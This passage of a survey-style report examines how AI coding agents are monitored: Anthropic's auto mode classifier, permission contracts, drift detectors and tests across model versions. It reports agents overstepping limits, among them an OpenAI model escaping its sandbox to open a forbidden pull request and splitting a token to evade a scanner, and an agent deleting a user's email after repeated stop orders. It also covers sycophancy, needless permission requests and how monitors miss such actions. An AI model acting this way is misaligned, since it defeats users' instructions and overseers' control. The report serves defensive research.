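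Vague wording did not clearly explain the misses, since the false negative rate was 80.8% for the most explicit instructions, 87.8% for the vaguest, and lowest, at 72.7%, for a level in between. The number of targets seemed to matter more. Surprisingly, auto mode let through 94.4% of unauthorised actions when the prompt named a single target, compared with 77.6% when the prompt was broadest. Part of this difference comes from the mix of tasks, but it fits the researchers' explanation that the classifier tends to flag commands that affect many things at once and to pass a command that deletes one particular branch, even if the branch belongs to someone else.

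In the branch-cleaning task, the classifier allowed 17 of 22 unauthorised actions. Anthropic's verdict on "clean up old branches" describes what the rules require, but the classifier may not apply them reliably.

The labels may also have inflated the false positive rate. The remark that a stale job "could use attention" authorises the agent to cancel that job under the researchers' rule, but it hardly counts as an order under Anthropic's instructions, so blocking the cancellation could be correct. One of Anthropic's examples of what auto mode should block is an agent that is told "cancel my job" and picks the job with the closest name. The classifier may therefore have followed its instructions in some of the 22 false positives. Retries also inflated the count, because the agent sometimes repeated a blocked command and each attempt counted separately.

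Auto mode made little difference at the level of whole tasks. The agent completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely with auto mode and 38 with no permission checks. The researchers ran each prompt only once per setting, so the difference of four tasks could be chance.

### Hardening and later tests

Anthropic strengthened the classifier in the months after launch. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the safety company Apollo Research spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The attacks covered data theft and other broad kinds of harmful behaviour. Anthropic used some of them to improve the classifier, mostly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo then tested the classifier again, including on attacks Anthropic had never had access to.

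Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. This suggests that the changes also help against attacks Anthropic had not studied.

But the fall from 12% to 7% was measured on attacks designed to cause harm. The 17% miss rate is for overeager actions, often taken after a remark that sounds a little like permission, and it may not have improved. Anthropic did not publish a new miss rate for these actions in August, or a false positive rate for the stronger classifier, so the effect on ordinary work is unknown.

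Some of the changes address weaknesses that the earlier tests exposed. The classifier now receives the current state of the repository before a command that could discard unsaved work. It also receives information about whether a destination is public, private or trusted before the agent uploads code there. Anthropic also introduced hard denies, categories of action that the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets to an outside service. The classifier no longer has to decide whether a user's remark counts as consent to these actions. A user who wants one has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

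The check now covers many people who never chose it. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a later version made it the starting mode on every plan. On October 22, Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps the following week.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested auto mode on two sets of coding tasks in October. On the first set, which contained a range of risks, 14.8% of tasks ended in harm with auto mode, compared with 19.7% without an approval step. The agent also completed fewer tasks safely with auto mode, 44.0% compared with 57.4%. In the second set, the user asked the agent to run a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote files, and 62.7% of tasks ended in harm with auto mode, compared with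 71.6% without approval. The researchers used models from other companies for both the agent and the classifier, and ran the unprotected agent in different software, so these results are better evidence about auto mode's design than about how well it works with Anthropic's models.

In one task, a user asked the agent to run "make migrate" to update a database. Auto mode allowed the command, which also deleted three tables. Nothing in the text of the request or the command indicated a problem.

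Wu and colleagues propose first running each command in an isolated environment whose earlier state can be restored. Their system, Caper, reports the effects to a language model, which decides whether to keep or undo them. When the researchers replaced auto mode's classifier in Claude Code with Caper, using the same models, harm on the second set fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. Caper blocked only 2.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. It can't undo a message already sent over the network, so the researchers disabled network access in the test environment. Caper supplies information that auto mode lacks, but a model still has to judge whether the user would accept the effects.

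### Permissions written in advance

A monitor can check actions against permissions set before the work starts, instead of interpreting the conversation at each step. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that this is more reliable, because a rule that allows an agent to read one folder gives the same result every time. In their April 2026 survey of 21 agent products, 16 let users set such permissions. They reported that none checked actions against an intention inferred from the user's prompt, although auto mode had been doing something very similar since March.

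Many rules people care about are hard to express this way. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examines security rules that developers wrote in CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions that Claude Code reads. An automated count found a matching built-in permission rule for 16.6% of them, but only about 35% of the matches held up when human annotators checked a sample, so the true share is probably closer to 6%. "Never commit secrets", for instance, is hard to express as a permission rule because it depends on what a file contains, and permission rules can only match things like a command, a path or a web domain.

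Permissions can also outlast the reason for them. *Lingering Authority* (2026) presents PORTICO, a monitor that gives an agent access for one part of a task and revokes it afterwards. In the paper's example, an agent changes a timeout setting in one file and then has to carry the change over to a second. A contract for the task lists the second file as available on request. The agent gains access when it reaches that step and loses access when the step is finished. It can never open a file the contract does not cover. An ordinary list of permitted files would have left the second file accessible for the whole session.

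*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes building similar limits into the operating system. Before starting, the agent declares the files, websites and tools it needs, and the system gives it an environment where it can't reach anything else. The declaration can also list actions that need a person's confirmation, such as sending an email.

Someone still has to write the contract. A system called PAuth derives permissions from the user's own words, but as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out, dividing a request into permissions can itself be ambiguous. If the user asks an agent to "clean up old branches", a program that writes the policy has to decide at the outset whether that includes remote branches. If the policy includes them, the agent can delete them without further checks; otherwise, it can't touch them until someone changes the policy.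 Auto mode has to deal with the same ambiguity, but later, when it can examine the actual command.

A written policy gives the user something to read and correct before the agent begins, but she may not notice missing rules. Wang, Li and Tian cite a system in which a language model generated only 71% of the rules needed.

Leaving the agent to resolve the ambiguity works badly. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), whose first author also led the independent test of auto mode, reports that agents given vague instructions for managing servers and other infrastructure tended to guess. They crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the agent and model. Stating the limits can help a great deal. When Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed an explicit statement of consent from otherwise identical prompts in *Overeager Coding Agents*, Claude Code's rate of overeager behaviour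 rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. This figure is unrelated to Anthropic's 17%, which is how often the monitor misses such behaviour.

If the user changes her mind, she can tell auto mode's agent to leave the release branches alone. The classifier receives her message along with the rest of the conversation, so the new instruction should apply to the next call. But her earlier permission is still in the conversation, and the classifier has to recognise that it no longer holds. A written permission remains in force until someone removes it or, in PORTICO, until that part of the task ends, and after that there is no need to interpret whether it still applies. Neither approach helps when the user has not mentioned the change, as with the traveller who would now pay more for a direct flight.

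Language models can recognize when permission has been withdrawn if the evidence is clear. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems by keeping each operation the same and changing only the evidence that someone had permitted it. For example, a refund might be allowed while an employee has authority to issue refunds and forbidden after that authority is revoked. Two of the systems judged all 160 cases correctly. A third, designed to detect harmful content, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations because the operations themselves were the same as the permitted ones.

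The two perfect scores contrast sharply with auto mode's results in the test by Ji and colleagues, where the classifier had to infer permission from the conversation without information about who owned what. The tests used different models and tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the larger problem may be the reference that actions are checked against. Capable models seem able to apply a clear statement of what the user permits, but users often do not provide one.

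Adding another reviewer does not solve this. Jing and colleagues also tried requiring two models to approve each request, using a separate set of 1,215 access requests. The second model caught the first model's only incorrect approval, but it also rejected 171 legitimate requests that the first had allowed. Auto mode instead lets a call through if either of its two judgements approves it, so its second stage reduces false alarms but increases misses.

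## Measuring drift over a long session

Auto mode decides on one tool call at a time, but a session can go wrong even when each decision is reasonable. Suppose a user asks an agent to make a slow web page load faster. The agent compresses the images, then replaces the library that displays them, then updates the packages the new library needs, and finally rewrites the checkout page, which relied on one of the old packages. Each step follows from the one before it, so a reviewer who judged each step by the previous one might allow them all, even though the user never asked for a new checkout page.

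### Why single steps look acceptable

*TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways in which a long trajectory can hide evidence of harm. The evidence may be sparse, with only a few telling steps among hundreds. It may be delayed, so that an early action causes trouble much later. Or it may be spread over several steps that are harmless on their own. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) gives an example of the third. A single transfer of $4,800 is normal, but five in a row to the same destination may be an attempt to stay below a reporting limit.

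When an agent fails a task, its first mistake often comes several steps before the end. *AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 78 simulated banking tasks that failed because the agent took a wrong action or left out a required one. In 62 of them, the first mistake came before the last required step, by a median of four required steps. Each first mistake led to about three more on average.

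Hong and colleagues propose judging the whole trajectory. One model condenses it into a short set of numbers, and a second model judges it using both those numbers and the full record. On ASSEBench, a collection of agent trajectories labelled safe or unsafe, this method missed between 11% and 15% of the unsafe ones, depending on the underlying model. Because the labels concern safety, these results don't show how well the method detects drift that is safe, as the new checkout page might be.

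### The deleted mailbox

Wang and colleagues describe an incident in which an agent kept deleting emails after its user told it to stop. It happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, who had connected OpenClaw to her email. According to her posts, which the developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced, she had asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". A screenshot shows it running commands to delete everything older than February 15 that was not on a list of emails to keep. Over the next three minutes she asked what it was doing and told it three times to stop.

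Yue blamed compaction, in which the agent's software replaces the older part of a session with a summary. This happens when the session fills the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. Yue wrote that her inbox was large enough to trigger compaction and that the summary lost her original instruction. If the summary described the task as clearing out old email and left out her condition, deleting the email would seem like the obvious next step.

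This explanation is plausible, but it is the user's own. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a later reply in which she said she had already removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files. She said she might have missed some and had not figured that part out yet. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) also attributes the explanation to her. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her new messages, which were not part of the older text. Someone would have to compare the summary with the original conversation to confirm that the instruction was missing.

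The same workflow had gone well for weeks on a small test inbox, which was probably never large enough to trigger compaction. A monitor that used those weeks as its reference would have had no warning of the problem. If it read the compacted conversation, it could also have lost the instruction, just as the agent did. A monitor needs its own copy of the user's messages, or a list of standing rules that the software carries over word for word.

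Agents also break instructions that are still in their context. Zhao and colleagues gave an agent written guidance after a failed run and recorded when it first broke that guidance on the next attempt. Of 173 reruns, 99% complied at the first step, 71% at the fifth and about half at the thirteenth. The researchers think the guidance slips out of the model's effective attention. However, they counted a run as non-compliant from its first violation onwards, so the compliance rate could only fall. Among runs still complying, about 8% broke the guidance at each step between the first and the fifth, and about 4% at each step after that. If the agent were steadily forgetting the guidance, this rate would rise, though it may have fallen because the runs that lasted longer were easier. Even a small constant risk at each step adds up over a long session.

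### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. It often kept trying when it met an obstacle that would have made earlier models stop.

In one test, the model was told to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the benchmark's instructions were to open a pull request on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then opened the pull request. A check on the pull request alone could have caught the mismatch, because the model was allowed to post only to Slack.

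OpenAI's other main example is harder for such a check. The model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem, and a scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token, a string that works like a password. The model split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them while the program was running, so the scanner never processed the complete string. OpenAI concluded that monitoring individual actions was no longer enough, because acceptable-looking steps can produce an outcome nobody would approve. But the model had openly explained what it was doing in both its comments to the user and its reasoning, so a monitor with access to either could have detected the problem much more easily than one with access only to the commands.

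OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews its actions as a session unfolds, looking for signs that it is getting around a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume the work after a false alarm. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at retaining instructions in long runs, and trained this model to retain them better.

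To test the safeguards, OpenAI reran a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It says the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and that every miss was low severity. One miss was a command to kill every process the model had permission to end, which timed out before it could do damage. OpenAI gave no miss rate or false positive rate, and the model did not always attempt the same actions as before. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the following weeks. Because OpenAI had changed both the model and the monitoring, these results do not show how much the monitor contributed.

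### Distance from the request

A cheaper approach is to calculate how far each action is from the request. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. For two embeddings *a* and *b*, a common measure is

distance = 1 − (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The distance is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and about 1 if they are unrelated.

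The Intent Drift Score, which *Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment* introduced at a workshop in 2025, combines signals about meaning, structure and timing into one number for the session so far. The score is prefix-monotone, which for a measure of drift means that adding a step never lowers it:

score(first *t* steps) ≤ score(first *t* + 1 steps)

A long stretch of normal work therefore can't hide an early departure. But an agent also keeps its high score after correcting itself, and a longer session has more chances to cross a fixed threshold. On dialogue and planning benchmarks, the score correlated with human ratings at above 0.82 and revealed drift earlier than BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words and phrases two texts share. The correlation shows that the score ranks sessions roughly as people do, but a user also needs to know how many false alarms a given threshold would produce.

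AgentTether applies the idea while an agent is running. It embeds the current action and the "active intent", which consists of the original task and the guidance AgentTether wrote after an earlier failed attempt. The threshold depends on what the action could do. A destructive action needs a distance of only 0.35 to raise suspicion, compared with 0.50 for most actions and 0.55 for gathering information. When a tool returns a result, AgentTether smooths the distances over five steps, giving the newest a weight of 0.3. In the usual form of such an average,

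average_t = 0.3 × x_t + 0.7 × average_(t−1)

where x_t is the distance at step *t*. If the average is 0.2 and the agent takes one odd step with a distance of 0.9, the average rises only to 0.41, so a single detour does not trigger the 0.50 threshold. A language model reviews the riskier cases before AgentTether steps in.

Zhao and colleagues tested the system on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which an agent has to follow a company's policies. The agent initially failed 123 of 261 tasks. Up to three retries without help fixed 53 of them, retries with written guidance fixed 74, and adding the live checks brought the total to 85. In banking, the hardest area, adding the live checks fixed 13 tasks that guidance alone had not, but failed to fix three that guidance alone had fixed.

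These results are for the whole system, whose live checks also look for repeated calls and unfinished corrections, so the gain of 11 tasks can't be credited to the distance measure. AgentTether also starts work only after a run has failed, and ordinary sessions, unlike the benchmark, don't report failure automatically.

A more basic problem is that distance reflects how relevant an action is, not whether the user authorised it. Yue's agent was deleting old email after she had asked which old email to delete. The topics are almost the same, so the distance could easily be below 0.35 even though she had forbidden the deletions. An embedding can also place "delete the local branches" close to "delete the remote branches". Conversely, an agent fixing a login page may have to read a database setting that has little to do with the words of the request, so the distance could be large even though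 the task requires that step.

### Adding up small deviations

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, can detect a series of deviations that are each too small to cross a threshold. The method goes back to the statistician E. S. Page, who published it in 1954 for industrial inspection. For a monitor that gives each step a score x_t, it works like this:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k), starting from S_0 = 0

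The constant *k* is the deviation the monitor tolerates at each step. Deviation above *k* adds to the sum S_t, and deviation below *k* reduces it, but never past zero. The monitor raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a threshold *h*. The table uses invented scores with *k* = 0.3 and *h* = 1.0, and includes an average smoothed with AgentTether's weight for comparison.

| Step | Score | Score − k | Cumulative sum | Smoothed average |
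|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | **1.2** | 0.52 |

The cumulative sum raises an alarm at step six. A monitor that flagged only single steps above 0.8 would never raise one. The smoothed average also crosses AgentTether's default threshold of 0.50 at step six, but the two methods differ when a deviation is small and persistent. If every score were 0.4, the average would stay at 0.4 and never reach the threshold, while the cumulative sum would grow by 0.1 per step and raise an alarm at step 11.

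*k* and *h* should be set according to how normal scores vary. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) gives common settings, with the tolerance *k* at the normal average plus half a standard deviation and the alarm threshold *h* at four standard deviations. If normal scores average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.2, then *k* is 0.3 and *h* is 0.8, and the alarm in the table still comes at step six. If normal scores were also independent and followed a bell curve, these settings would produce a false alarm about once every 340 steps, or once in three sessions of the average length in SWE-chat. They would detect a lasting rise of one standard deviation after about eight steps. Raising *h* reduces false alarms but also delays real ones.

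An agent's scores are rarely independent of one another. An agent that spends ten steps investigating an unfamiliar part of a project may get ten high scores in a row for a single legitimate reason. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore suggests looking for a change in how each observation depends on the ones before it.

Results with real models have been poor so far. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tuned detectors on one model and applied them unchanged to two others, in conversations with and without a drift scheduled by the researchers. A cumulative sum detected 6 of 18 drifting conversations with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A simpler threshold on a different score detected 11 and 16, respectively, but it also raised alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations without a scheduled drift. The design caused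 part of the failure, because the first change came at turn 34 but the averaging window and a waiting period prevented any alarm before turn 40.

The study also found that when the full history stayed in the conversation, performance began to decline at the first turn. A monitor that learns what is normal from the opening of a session would therefore learn from behaviour that is already getting worse, and better settings would not solve this problem.

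### Departures from a plan

LivePlan, a monitor for coding agents, uses a prescribed plan as its reference, so it doesn't need an early sample of normal behaviour. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, built it for agents that fix reported bugs. The agent's instructions set out the phases of the work, from finding the faulty code to testing the repair. Before each action runs, LivePlan adds it to a record of the phases and a graph of the steps so far, and checks them for ten patterns using fixed rules:

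| Kind of departure | Patterns | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped phase | Edits before finding the fault; finishes without an edit; submits without testing | Block |
| Loop | Repeats the same reasoning; repeats the same actions | Block |
| Stagnation | Spends too long searching, reproducing the bug, editing or testing (four patterns) | Allow, with advice |
| Repetition | Returns to an earlier action | Allow, with advice |

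The advice is either a standard message or a suggestion from a stronger language model. After blocking the agent several times in a row, LivePlan lets it proceed so that the work doesn't stall.

Liu and colleagues tested the monitor on SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Verified, two collections of real software issues where automated tests decide whether a repair works. With DeepSeek-V3 as the agent, the share of issues solved on the Python part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 21.8% to 34.1%. Some of this gain came from the stronger adviser. Asking the adviser to comment every five steps, without the monitor, raised the share to 28.8%, so choosing when to intervene added about five points. With the other two agents, it added between two and three and a half points.

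An agent that solves more issues has not necessarily stayed closer to its user's wishes, because the plan comes from the agent's designers. If a user says "just fix the typo and don't run the tests", LivePlan would block an agent that obeyed, because it skipped a phase. But the new checkout page could pass all ten checks if the agent located, edited and tested everything in the right order.

### Departures from normal tool use

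Another kind of reference is a statistical picture of which tools an agent normally uses. Marín and Chaudhary propose comparing recent tool calls with earlier ones by their Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p_i × ln(p_i ÷ q_i)

Here p_i is the recent share of calls that go to tool *i*, and q_i is the earlier share. If an agent's calls shift from 80% file reads and 20% file writes to half of each, D is about 0.22. If the shares stay the same, D is 0, even if the agent is now writing to the wrong files. The two researchers have not yet tested their system.

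*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) compares this kind of measure with a plan derived from the user's request. Before the agent reads anything, a language model turns the request into an intent graph. Each node is a goal, with the tools it needs and limits on their use, and arrows show which goals must come first. Ordinary code then checks every call against the graph. If a user asks who else is invited to an event, the graph contains only calendar and contact lookups. If the event's description contains a planted instruction to email an attacker, the code blocks the email because no goal in the graph requires it.

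Shavit replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark for planted instructions. On the test tasks, the full set of checks cut the attackers' success rate from 45.7% to 3.3%, but it also flagged 40% of the tasks that contained no attack. Exempting tools that only read the user's own data and dropping the rules about order reduced that false-alarm rate to 25%. The recordings come from an older model, and in a small live trial with a newer one, the agent ignored the planted instruction in all 20 runs.

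Shavit then built a fingerprint of tool use over the last 20 calls, covering how often the agent used each tool, how much the inputs varied and the timing. The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a fingerprint φ is:

D = √[(φ − μ)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (φ − μ)]

where μ is the normal fingerprint, Σ describes how its parts usually vary together, and λI is a small correction that keeps the calculation stable. A change in something that often varies counts for less than the same change in something that hardly ever does.

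To test it, he joined short AgentDojo tasks into sessions of about 51 calls for 12 invented users. In some sessions, planted instructions hijacked a few calls. In others, the tasks gradually shifted towards those of a different user. The table gives the share of these calls that each method detected when it wrongly flagged 5% of normal ones:

| Method | Hijacked calls | Gradual shift |
|---|---|---|
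| Check against the intent graph | 76.2% | 5.0% |
| Fingerprint compared with the same session | 11.4% | 14.9% |
| Fingerprint compared with the user's earlier sessions | 7.2% | 12.8% |

Detecting 5% while wrongly flagging 5% is no better than chance. The intent graph can't detect the gradual shift because each new task gets its own graph, and the agent's calls fit it. The fingerprint does slightly better but still misses at least 85% and raises two or three false alarms in a typical session. The test also changes who is asking rather than how the agent behaves, so it provides little evidence about an agent that slowly strays from an unchanged request.

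A graph made at the start has an advantage in that case because it does not depend on what the agent remembers. A graph of Yue's request should have contained tools for reading email and none for deleting it, and compaction would not have changed the graph.

Measures of normal behaviour also depend on careful calibration. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) simulated 17 agents and measured drift in embeddings of their written reasoning. When they set the threshold by comparing two halves of the reference data, a common method, the monitor wrongly flagged about 90% of the highest-risk agents that were behaving normally. These false alarms disappeared when they set the threshold with the same calculation and sample size that the monitor would use in operation.

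### Evidence from simulations

One widely quotable figure for drift, a 42% fall in task success, also comes from a simulation. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes an Agent Stability Index for groups of agents that work together:

ASI = 0.30 × consistency + 0.25 × tool use + 0.25 × coordination + 0.20 × boundaries

Each term is the average of three measures on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfectly stable. "Boundaries" covers response length, new kinds of error, and how often people have to step in. The first 20 interactions serve as the reference. The index covers a window of 50 interactions at a time and signals drift when it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

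The weights allow a large failure to go undetected. If all three measures of tool use fell to zero and every other measure stayed perfect, the index would be exactly 0.75, which would not trigger an alarm.

Rath simulated 847 workflows in business automation, finance and compliance. The simulation used assumed behaviour for models such as GPT-4 and generated labels for correct answers. The index first fell below 0.85 after a median of 73 interactions. Task success was 87.3% in stable systems and 50.6% in drifting ones, a relative fall of 42%. These figures are projections, because they follow from assumptions about how quickly agents get worse. The comparison between stable and drifting systems is also partly circular, because the index includes human interventions and Rath then reports that systems with a low index need more of them.

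Researchers have nevertheless begun to cite the figures as evidence. Marín and Chaudhary use them to support their claim that agents can become unsafe within hundreds of operations. They say that Rath simulated the workflows, but they cite the results under the heading "Anchoring to observed data".

Measurements of real models suggest a less alarming pattern. *Drift No More?* (2025) tracked how far models' responses diverged from those of a reference model over many turns. The divergence levelled off instead of accelerating, and ratings by a language-model judge stayed stable or improved slightly. Targeted interventions reduced the divergence. The decline Rath describes could still occur in other settings, but these results are a reason not to assume that every long session gets steadily worse.

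### When the user changes the request

Arike, Donoway and colleagues, in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, define goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. But an agent also deviates from its original objective when its user changes the request. Suppose a traveller asks an agent to find the cheapest hotel in a city, then tells it to find one next to the hospital where her mother is staying. Measured against the first request, the agent's next steps might each score 0.7. With *k* = 0.3 and *h* = 1.0, a cumulative sum starting from zero would raise an alarm after three of these steps, even though the agent is doing what she asked.

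The opposite error is probably more harmful. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) compared how well models handled the same final request in different conversations. Models scored 0.778 when the request came in a single message and 0.734 when neutral confirmations followed it over several turns. The score fell to 0.469 when the user reached the request by changing earlier ones, so the length of the conversation explains little of the loss. If the user no longer wants the cheapest hotel but the agent keeps looking for it, a monitor that still uses the first request will not detect the error.

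A monitor can avoid both errors by updating its reference and resetting the cumulative sum to zero whenever the user changes the task. But it first has to detect the change. If it resets after every new message, it discards evidence of drift that had been building up. If the traveller only says "thanks, keep going", the monitor should leave the sum unchanged.

*Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) suggests a more precise form of update. Its benchmark represents the user's intention as a structured record and each change as an edit to that record, such as removing a requirement or replacing its value. In the hotel search, an edit would replace "lowest price" with "next to the hospital" and leave the dates and the number of guests unchanged. The benchmark's designers know the true intention because they constructed it, but a monitor in ordinary use would have to infer each edit from what the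 traveller writes.

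## Detecting changes between sessions and model versions

During a session, a monitor can compare the agent's work with a request the user has just typed. When she comes back a week later, much of what she expects comes from earlier sessions, and she may never put it into words. If her agent has always shown her a draft before sending an email, she will probably assume that it still does. That expectation can go out of date while she is away:

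| What has changed | Trace a monitor can read | What the trace leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier has updated the model or its settings | Version number and release notes, if the supplier publishes them | How the agent will now behave |
| The agent has stored more notes about the user | The notes, and the dates they changed | Whether a note alters what the agent does |
| The user's circumstances, but not an old permission | The rule, and each use of it | Whether she still wants it |

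Claude Code users can look up their version number in Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), which gives a date and a list of changes for each release. Changes on a supplier's servers may leave no such record. For example, a supplier can change the system prompt, the standing instructions it places before the user's messages. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) counts three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached people using the chatbot Grok on X.

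An agent's memory is easier to inspect. Suppose a user in a hurry tells a coding agent to skip the tests for one small fix, and the agent stores "user prefers to skip tests". A monitor that compares copies of the memory saved after each session will find the new line, but it still has to detect that the agent has turned an exception into a rule.

Comparing copies doesn't catch an old permission, because the permission is the same in both. A monitor could instead flag a permission when it reaches a certain age, or when the agent first uses it for a new kind of task. The second check targets the overextended authority that Wang and colleagues found in the incidents they studied.

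### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model more sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. This case involves a chatbot's replies rather than an agent's actions, but OpenAI published two accounts of how its tests missed a change that users noticed within days.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A reward signal is a score that training teaches the model to raise. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not report an experiment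 that isolated the cause.

OpenAI's fixed tests generally gave good results before launch. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with other users'. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval, and decided to rely on the users' approval.

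People often enjoy flattery, so the fault itself could have raised their ratings. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were also one of the A/B test's measures, so OpenAI was partly checking the model against the same signal it had just trained the model to satisfy. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

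OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as endorsing harmful and delusional statements. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

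OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle, so it did not announce the update in advance, and it gave few details in its release notes. Someone who relied on ChatGPT for frank criticism of a business plan could have taken the new praise as a sign that the plan had improved.

OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let behavioural problems block a release even when the A/B results look good. To find faults it has not thought to test for, the company still depends on testers' impressions and user reports.

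### Claude Code in spring 2026

A year later, Anthropic took about seven weeks to explain publicly why Claude Code had got worse for some users. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes:

| Dates in 2026 | Change | Sessions affected |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 to April 7 | Lower default setting for how much the model reasons | Those using the default |
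| March 26 to April 10 | A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | Those left idle for over an hour |
| April 16 to April 20 | A system prompt limiting the length of the agent's messages | Those on three recent models |

Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user resumed an idle session. A bug made the software clear it again on every later turn, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions. Users described the agent as forgetful and repetitive. The bug got past code reviews, automated tests and employees' own use of the product, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. A limit on message length also passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found a 3% drop on one test only when it ran a broader set of tests during its investigation.

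Some users had gathered their own evidence, including Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip company AMD, who analysed more than 6,800 sessions. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports that the agent was giving up early, dodging responsibility or asking for unnecessary permission about ten times a day, up from zero in early March. According to LeadDev, she also found that it was less likely to read files before working on them.

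Part of Laurenzo's analysis relied on the reasoning in saved transcripts. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on Hacker News that a setting introduced in February hid reasoning from the display without reducing it. A drop in visible reasoning could therefore reflect a change in what was recorded rather than in the agent. This objection doesn't explain the early stopping. Laurenzo said the decline began around February, before the first of Anthropic's three changes, so those changes may not account for everything she observed.

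Anthropic says it at first found the complaints hard to tell apart from normal variation in feedback. Fortune (2026) reported that some users cancelled their subscriptions and others said they felt "gaslit" by the company's response.

The changes did not affect Anthropic's API, which developers' own software uses to call the model. A monitor that tested the model through the API would have missed the problems Claude Code users were having. To catch such changes, a test has to run the whole product, with its settings and memory, and include situations such as resuming an old session.

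### Fixed test prompts

A before-and-after test runs the same prompts on the old and new versions and compares the results. Researchers were already doing this when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* in 2023.

The most useful prompts come from the user's own work. They might include a task she repeats every week, a task that tests a rule the agent has broken before, and a request where it should stop and ask. The tester has to decide in advance what counts as a pass and restore the same files and accounts before each run. For the user who expects drafts, a prompt could ask the agent to answer a colleague's email, and the agent would pass only if it showed her a draft and sent nothing. A few prompts should cover things she relies on but never asked for, such as honest criticism.

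An agent may pass a test once and fail it the next time, so a single run of each version says little. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, proposes three verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. The new version has got worse if

p_new < p_old − δ

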